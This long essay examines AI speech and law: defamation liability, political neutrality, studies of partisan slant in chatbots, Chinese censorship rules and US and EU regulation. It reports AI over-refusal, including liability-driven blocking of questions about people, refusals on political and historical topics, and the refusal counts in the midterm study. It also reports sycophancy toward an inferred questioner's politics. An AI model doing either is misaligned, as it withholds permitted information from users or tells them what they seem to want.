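Nobody seems to have measured how the threat of liability changes what AI systems say about real people, but the incentives are worrying. A system can avoid stating falsehoods by saying nothing, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can avoid defaming Starbuck in its answers by blocking every question about him. A newspaper has reason to take some legal risk because it sells stories about people. A company with a general-purpose system earns very little from any one answer about a person, so a single lawsuit could easily cost it more than everything it would gain by answering.

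Strict liability would give companies the strongest reason to withhold accurate answers, since even the most careful company would be liable for its mistakes. Liability that begins with a complaint is milder but open to abuse. A politician with a criminal conviction could report accurate answers about it as false, and the company might block his name rather than investigate. Voters would then lose true information because of a law meant to protect them from falsehoods. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar danger on a larger scale, in which models trained to avoid toxic content refuse to discuss historical atrocities and so help to erase them.

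A court that used the design test could reduce the temptation to keep systems silent by setting a narrower requirement, such as allowing a system to accuse a named person of a crime only if it has retrieved a source that supports the accusation. That would have stopped the claim about Walters, and many of those about Starbuck if, as he alleges, the chatbot fabricated its sources. The system would also have to check what the source says. Keene alleges that Google attributed to Wikipedia a claim that he had received a life sentence, and that the article said no such thing.

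## Should an AI system be politically even-handed?

An AI system can favour one side even when every sentence it writes is true. If a user asks whether voter tests are a good idea, it might give four sound arguments against them and none for them. Critics who call that answer biased usually want the system to be neutral, but they mean different things by "neutral".

### Four kinds of neutrality on the death penalty

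Suppose a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A developer that wants a neutral system could aim for any of these:

- *Abstaining.* The system gives no opinion of its own.
- *Presenting each side.* It sets out the main arguments for abolishing the death penalty and for keeping it.
- *Treating mirrored requests alike.* If one user wants an essay against the death penalty and another wants an essay for it, both get essays of the same quality.
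- *Leaving opinion where it was.* After millions of conversations, the same shares of users support and oppose the death penalty as before.

Treating opposing requests alike, presenting each side, and abstaining from opinions conflict when users ask for persuasive essays. A system that writes one user an essay for the death penalty and another user an essay against it treats them alike, but each essay presents only one side. A system that abstains too strictly can also treat both users alike by refusing them both, which leaves them with no arguments. And a system can write equally good essays for both users, yet tell anyone who asks directly that the death penalty should be abolished.

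Trying to leave public opinion unchanged conflicts with almost every other aim of even-handedness. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a fair account of both sides might give supporters more unfamiliar arguments than it gives opponents, and more supporters might change their minds. To prevent this, the developer would have to weaken whichever case was persuading people. Mill wanted discussion because it can change minds, and a system that weakened good arguments to keep opinion stable would be manipulating its users.

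### Can a system be neutral by degrees?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral. Neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. Moderate views are also political, so a system can't become neutral by taking a position between left and right. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to discover. The technical obstacles are that people choose the training data and grade the answers, and that a model's replies vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

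The argument about tolerance is weaker than it seems. Although fairness is a value, supporters and opponents of the death penalty can both accept that a system should describe their reasons fairly. The argument about silence is stronger, but it is mainly an objection to abstaining.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate political neutrality. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approach it. For a single question, a system can refuse to answer, say something related instead, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the slant. Across all its answers, a system can treat users alike whatever their politics or reflect each user's politics, and its developer can publish the system's leanings. Finally, many systems with different slants might balance one another, as newspapers can.

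Each method has a drawback. A system that reflects a user's politics gives her what she wants but shields her from objections to her views. A market of slanted systems works only if users know each system's slant, so Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a system's leanings by type. A seller's own description may not be enough. The social network Gab says it built its Arya model on conservative principles, but Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones.

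### When balance misleads

In February 2024, someone asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. This reply is an example of false balance, which means presenting a weak position as though it were as credible as a strong one. Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recounts the exchange in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* and adds that Google quickly fixed the problem.

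Less absurd cases are harder to judge. Fisher and colleagues asked four models for opinions on statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought a good system would answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Presenting several viewpoints would be a strange response to a question about slavery, but the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, and people who accept human rights can reasonably disagree about that.

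As with truthfulness, even-handedness depends largely on separating facts from values. A system should present each side on whether murderers deserve to die, but it should report what the evidence supports on whether executions deter murder, even if that helps one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* makes a related objection to tests of slant. It argues that right-leaning positions on some topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding balance would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

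That objection is sound for facts, but not for every question related to them. Scientists agree that people are warming the climate, but that doesn't settle how high a carbon tax should be. The appeal to human rights needs more caution, because a developer could exempt almost any policy it liked from debate by calling it a right.

### Giving a model a political quiz

Many researchers have measured political slant by giving models quizzes designed for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used two common quizzes. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. The Pew Research Center's typology quiz compares a respondent's result with the wider population. Such quizzes typically place leading models on the left.

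The results of political tests on AI models depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected their scores.

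A model's political answers also depend on who it infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that sharply divide Americans. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user introduced herself as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when she introduced herself as a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up, the models usually guessed that the unidentified user was a researcher, pollster or academic, and they predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

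Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that these quizzes partly measure how a model adapts to an imagined examiner. The left lean could still be real, since it might also appear for an ordinary user who doesn't mention her politics. The adaptation is also a fault, because a conservative who tells the system her views and asks it to test them may only hear them repeated.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

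People seldom ask a system to complete a quiz, so developers have built tests closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the Mexican border, for example, the charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one includes a claim that the country is being invaded.

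OpenAI had its GPT-5 thinking model grade the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), the worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in replies to charged questions and was greatest when those questions had a liberal slant.

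OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share of *political* replies that show bias would be more informative. The test also left out answers that rely on web search.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

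One pair concerns the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed in 2010. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue the opposing side. Suppose a model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs on how many people gained insurance, and the second with four bullet points about premiums. The grader should fail that pair, but should pass it if both answers contain three well-supported paragraphs. The score is roughly the share of pairs that pass, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% implies that about 80 pairs failed.

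The score doesn't show which side got the worse reply in those 80 pairs. It might have been each side half the time, or conservatives every time. Two equally inaccurate essays could also pass. If the evidence is better on one side, asking for similarly strong evidence in both essays rewards a model that pads the weaker essay or holds back in the stronger one. The pair also doesn't show what the model would tell someone who asks directly whether the law worked.

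Both companies used their own models as graders, which Hall compares to letting students grade their own exams. If training has given a model a slant, that slant may also affect its judgments of fairness. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so this is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. The two graders also applied the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

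Anthropic's grader did rank two competitors above Anthropic's own models, and the company published its requests and grading instructions so others could repeat the test. A bigger problem may have been that Claude ran with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

### What Democrats and Republicans see

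Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked the public to judge instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of them. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

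One reply, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters judged it left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. People generally rated such replies as less biased and of higher quality. In a later round, in summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred unslanted replies, even to ones that favoured their own party.

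That later round also ranked Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, a few months before Anthropic's test gave Grok 4 a score of 96%. Both results can be right because Hall's team asked open questions and looked at which side the model took, while Anthropic asked for each side in turn and compared the quality of the answers. A system may therefore be fair to users who ask it to argue a particular side but give slanted answers to users who haven't made up their minds.

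Public ratings also have a weakness, because they measure slant relative to the raters. The Alibaba reply would probably seem much less partisan in a country that abolished the death penalty decades ago. Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral but be factually wrong, and that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo.

### Results for 2026 models

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six newer models questions from the same study, and a reporter sorted the replies by hand. Schaul reports that OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers, while Google's mostly presented both sides. The table shows The Decoder's figures from the *Post*'s test alongside Anthropic's earlier scores for the same companies.

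| Developer | Mirrored requests treated alike (Anthropic, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (*Post*, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies rank in the same order on both tests, but the *Post* found much larger differences between them. This may be partly because it limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. Still, Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. It was the only model to give an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which many people would consider false balance.

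*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study of writing tasks, reports milder results. The researchers collected 148,302 replies from six models before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of request, such as essays and blog posts, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant. ChatGPT's model wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most from the rest on subjects such as migration, crime and gender.

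Earlier that year, Danish researchers asked models to take positions on statements from candidate questionnaires and reached a harsher conclusion. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) presents their findings as a reason not to use chatbots for political advice. The two studies covered different countries and models, but their methods may also explain much of the disagreement, since a questionnaire, unlike an essay, forces a model to take a position.

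Tests using news questions also found slant. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how common bias was. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

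In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in the US midterm elections and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the models answered three times for each of 479 races, with web search on. Among replies that chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. Neither model's picks simply matched local opinion. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

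Those percentages leave out refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's 1,437 replies. When the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked about 441 of the races. Search may therefore have influenced its choices. X and a Christian conservative voter guide each appeared in the search results for about four in ten of its answers. Convovo used the interface for software developers, and OpenAI objected that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to answer the question, so few voters are likely to have seen these recommendations unless another company's product passed them on.

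### Could a law require balance?

American law has required political even-handedness of broadcasters but not of newspapers. The fairness doctrine applied to licensed radio and television stations from 1949, partly because, as Hall explains, frequencies were scarce and the market might not give the public access to all the relevant arguments.

The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court reasoned that many more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies available. It concluded that the government could therefore require licence holders to share their frequencies, and that the public's right to hear a range of views outweighed the station's wish to choose what to air.

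Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, demanded that the *Herald* print his replies to its hostile editorials, as state law required. His side argued that a few owners now controlled the press and that ordinary people had no realistic way to answer back. The Court described this problem at length but struck down the law, because the government may not tell editors what to print.

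*Red Lion* rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and in that respect an answer system is more like a newspaper than a broadcaster. Nobody needs a government licence to run an answer system, and one company's model doesn't interfere with another's. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, which keeps the number of competitors small, but so was starting a newspaper in Miami, and the Court did not accept that as a reason to compel publication. The Court has since protected the editorial choices of social media platforms in *Moody*.

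The comparison with a newspaper isn't perfect. One of the Court's objections in *Tornillo* was that printing a reply takes up space and money the paper could have used for something else, but an extra paragraph costs an AI company almost nothing. A developer also has a weaker claim than an editor to have chosen each answer. But a user can ask for the opposing case and get it within seconds, which a radio listener in 1969 could not do, so there is less need for a law requiring it.

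A balance rule might also make systems avoid controversy. The broadcasters in *Red Lion* warned that they would drop contentious subjects, and the Court called this speculative. In *Tornillo*, the Court accepted much the same prediction about newspaper editors. Critics of the fairness doctrine say that stations did avoid contentious subjects. Regulators repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many other sources of news.

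The prediction is plausible for answer systems, since refusing both of two mirrored requests is easier than proving that two essays are equally good. To prevent such refusals, a law would have to forbid them too, and officials would then decide which opinions deserve an essay. Companies have a reason to keep answering, because users prefer answers that explain every side. That reason might not be enough under a law as strict as the one in Brown's Political Bias, which would ban any chatbot that failed its test.

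These problems come partly from American doctrine, and other democracies do require some balance. British broadcasters must show "due impartiality" on political controversies, which doesn't require equal time for every view and so lets them avoid false balance. But a regulator still has to decide how much impartiality is due. A milder law for AI could require companies to publish the results of tests for political slant, or to let outside researchers run their own. Even that law would have to specify which tests count, and Grok could be rated left-leaning, fair or right-leaning depending on the test.

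## May governments influence what AI systems say?

A law requiring balanced answers would at least be public, and companies could challenge it in court. Governments can also influence AI answers through laws that are mainly about something else, through conditions on what they buy, or by letting a company know what they prefer. These methods usually restrict less than a ban, but they are harder for users to notice.

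### Rules about what a model may say

China has some of the most detailed rules. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the filtering of Chinese models to older laws as well, including the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content that penalise companies for failing to filter.

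A 2024 technical standard explains how to test for compliance. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and testers must find at least 90% of a sample of the answers acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those the testers try. It needs at least 500 more that the model should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may decline no more than 5% of those tried. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether, because the model must discuss the Chinese system acceptably.

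The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. That comparison does not show whether Chinese models simply refuse more political questions in general. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a test of ten models that helps answer this by keeping the request the same and changing the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place.

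In the same experiment, the models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern in 2013 on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refuse some requests for criticism that involves no organising.

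*InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses another method to separate censorship from general caution. It tests whether models comply with requests about 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Ten of the 19 models complied with these requests nearly as often as with requests about harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests about China (83%) than with those about harmless claims (70%), so its caution was not specific to China. Political censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese labs.

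Users outside China can't necessarily escape the rules by downloading a model and running it themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research finding that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to models trained on R1's output. A filter on the company's servers wouldn't have that effect, so DeepSeek probably introduced the censorship during training. The Oversight Board's results on criticism of repressive governments suggest that restrictive laws may also affect foreign companies' models.

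Models from outside China also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, in six languages, about political figures. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from all three places, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience.

The free speech objection to China's rules is Mill's argument from fallibility, which is especially strong when the opinions a government suppresses are about itself. China's best defence is that a model is not a citizen with rights, that it reaches an enormous number of people, and that every state restricts incitement to protect public order. But the model's readers have rights even if the model does not, and these rules suppress peaceful criticism and accurate history as well as incitement.

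Turkey relied on an ordinary criminal law instead. In July 2025 Grok posted vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, among others, in public replies on the social network X. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by prison. A court in Ankara ordered restrictions, and the authorities blocked about 50 of Grok's posts. Turkey could say in its defence that the posts were abuse rather than argument, and that blocking individual posts was far more restrained than blocking all of YouTube, as in *Cengiz*. But in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that punishing a man under the insult law had violated his freedom of expression, because a state may not give its president special protection from criticism.

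Some binding rules are much easier to defend. Since August 2026, Minnesota has barred companies from letting users generate realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. xAI sued, calling the law an overbroad, content-based restriction. Minnesota can answer that such an image injures the person in it, whatever opinion it expresses. Two courts have considered the case, but neither has yet said who is right. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and did not discuss how likely the company was to win on free speech grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the appeals court then paused enforcement in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

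### Colorado's discrimination law

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act that required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six constitutional claims, centered on the argument that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force xAI to change its training data and system prompts. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses Colorado of embedding its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

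Colorado's best reply is that it was regulating decisions, not opinions. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and the model gives lower scores to applicants from Black neighbourhoods. A law against this will change some of the model's text, but only because the bank discriminates through that text. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who must take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Few people would say that a ban on discriminatory hiring violates his freedom of speech. *Moody*, which protects platforms' choices about what to publish, doesn't help xAI much here, since a bank's loan score isn't published opinion.

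Two details of the 2024 law gave xAI a better argument. Colorado did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and so took one side in a political dispute about what discrimination is. The law also listed question-answering chatbots among the technologies that were normally not high-risk, but only if their usage policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. A chatbot that plays no part in decisions about people would probably have fallen outside the law anyway. Still, a cautious company might have adopted such a policy and then had its chatbot refuse to write the case for voter tests, even though that has nothing to do with decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

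No court has had to weigh these arguments, because federal and state officials acted first. Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department intervened against Colorado. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. StateScoop quotes a joint motion in which Colorado's attorney general said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he finished making rules under it. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge stayed enforcement in late April.

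On 14 May, Colorado repealed and replaced the act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, says it drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged, which may make some or all of the company's claims moot. The suit has still continued. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended and that a hearing on draft rules was set for the 26th. Once Colorado adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction.

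### California's list of ingredients

California requires less. Its law AB 2013 makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data used to build generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it.

xAI argues that this is compelled speech, that it exposes trade secrets, and that California is indirectly trying to change its models' opinions by targeting the data behind them. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found nothing in the text to suggest that California wanted to influence outputs. A customer might want to know whether a model had learned from certain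 medical data, for example, before relying on it for medical questions. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but Bernal thought they were entitled to do so.

Bernal therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech, which American law protects less strongly than political speech. The state still has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought there was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that test, for instance by showing that the summaries are of little use to customers, but xAI hadn't yet shown that it was likely to win.

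On appeal, California's attorney general called the required disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A brief described by the surveillance watchdog S.T.O.P. compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks for an even more lenient test, which American courts use for some purely factual disclosures. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, also supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

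That support is sensible, because a reader loses no answers when a developer has to describe its data. The requirement to explain the purpose of any cleaning is the most delicate one. If xAI had removed newspapers it considered biased, it might have to say so, and that explanation looks more like an editorial judgement than like an ingredient. An official who disliked the explanation could then lean on the company to change it. But this is a reason to restrain the official, and without the disclosure the public might never learn that the newspapers were missing. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and it had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

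### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large online services manage the risks they create. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, public security, minors and fundamental rights.

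The classification clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether it covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a user in Lisbon who asks about voter tests can't know whether the extra duties apply to the answer she gets, since that may depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web.

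The Act doesn't list opinions that ChatGPT must leave out. The free speech objection is that "negative effects" on elections or civic discourse is a vague phrase, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A cautious compliance department might therefore treat even an essay in favour of voter tests as a risk to elections.

The EU's best defence is that freedom of expression is one of the rights that companies must assess, so a system that refuses too much also creates a risk. The Act also requires independent audits and gives outside researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same access to look for lawful arguments that ChatGPT withholds. Whether this defence succeeds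 will depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI, because the company will learn to refuse if the Commission asks only about harmful answers and never about lawful answers that ChatGPT withholds.

### Conditions on what the government buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office, OMB, followed in December with a memo numbered M-26-04. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the order's two principles:

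- *Truth-seeking.* A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It should put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

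Vendors must give agencies a usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that break the principles, and documents that summarise the model's training, risks or test results. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, what the safety filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use paired political requests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor has changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

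A government needs some criteria for choosing the tools it buys. A veterans' office that buys a chatbot to explain pensions can reasonably insist that the chatbot stay out of party politics. The chatbot answers veterans on the government's behalf, and voters should be able to hold somebody responsible for its answers. A company that loses the contract can still say what it likes to everyone else. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court similarly let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that the funded projects gave no abortion counselling.

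*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. Congress had offered funding to groups fighting HIV abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it dictated what the groups had to profess outside the work the government was paying for. By the same reasoning, the government may specify how its own pensions chatbot behaves but may not make a contract depend on what ChatGPT tells the public.

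M-26-04 does not cross that line as written. It covers only models that agencies buy, exempts national security systems, and expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. A vendor might satisfy it by giving federal users a separate system prompt. But system prompts can't fix everything, and the memo also lets agencies ask about training. If a company retrains its model to please a federal customer, its other users may get the retrained model too, because maintaining two versions is expensive. The government hasn't ordered this, and a court might find it lawful, but it still gives one customer considerable influence over what all the model's users read.

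The principles are close to what many critics of slanted AI want, and the neutrality principle sensibly leaves users free to ask for a one-sided essay. The executive order is less neutral than its principles, since it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology. A vendor reading both documents could reasonably conclude that a left-leaning answer would put its contract at greater risk than a right-leaning one. Whether it would depends on how agencies handle complaints. A good test would be how they respond to a model that praises the president's policies unprompted. M-26-04 prohibits that as clearly as it prohibits the opposite slant.

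### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can influence an AI system's answers without a law or contract. An election officer who tells OpenAI that ChatGPT is giving out the wrong polling date is helping voters, and a minister who says in public that a chatbot treats her party unfairly is entitled to her opinion. This informal influence, known as jawboning, becomes censorship when the official resorts to coercion.

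American courts draw this line using *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to a paperback distributor, listing publications it considered objectionable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions and that it had given the police its lists. A police officer would visit afterwards to ask what he had done. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court called this a system of informal censorship and held it unconstitutional.

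In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to pressure through a third party. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Lower courts had considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The Court found these factors useful but made none of them decisive.

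Missouri provides a fairly clear example involving AI. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism had put Donald Trump last. He demanded internal records about how the chatbots produced such answers. He also suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law and might lose a federal immunity from lawsuits.

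Bailey's best defence is that attorneys general are supposed to investigate deception, and a company that advertises objective answers while secretly slanting them deceives its customers. A slanted ranking could be evidence of that. But he had the power to investigate and sue, he mentioned legal consequences, and he was responding to an unflattering opinion about the leader of his own party. A ranking of presidents from best to worst can rest on factual errors, which an official may point out, but the ranking itself isn't a fact that Missouri can check. Under *Vullo*, an official may not use a genuine legal power to punish a view he dislikes.

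Missouri had earlier argued the other side of this question when it, Louisiana and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they hadn't adequately shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions or were likely to cause more.

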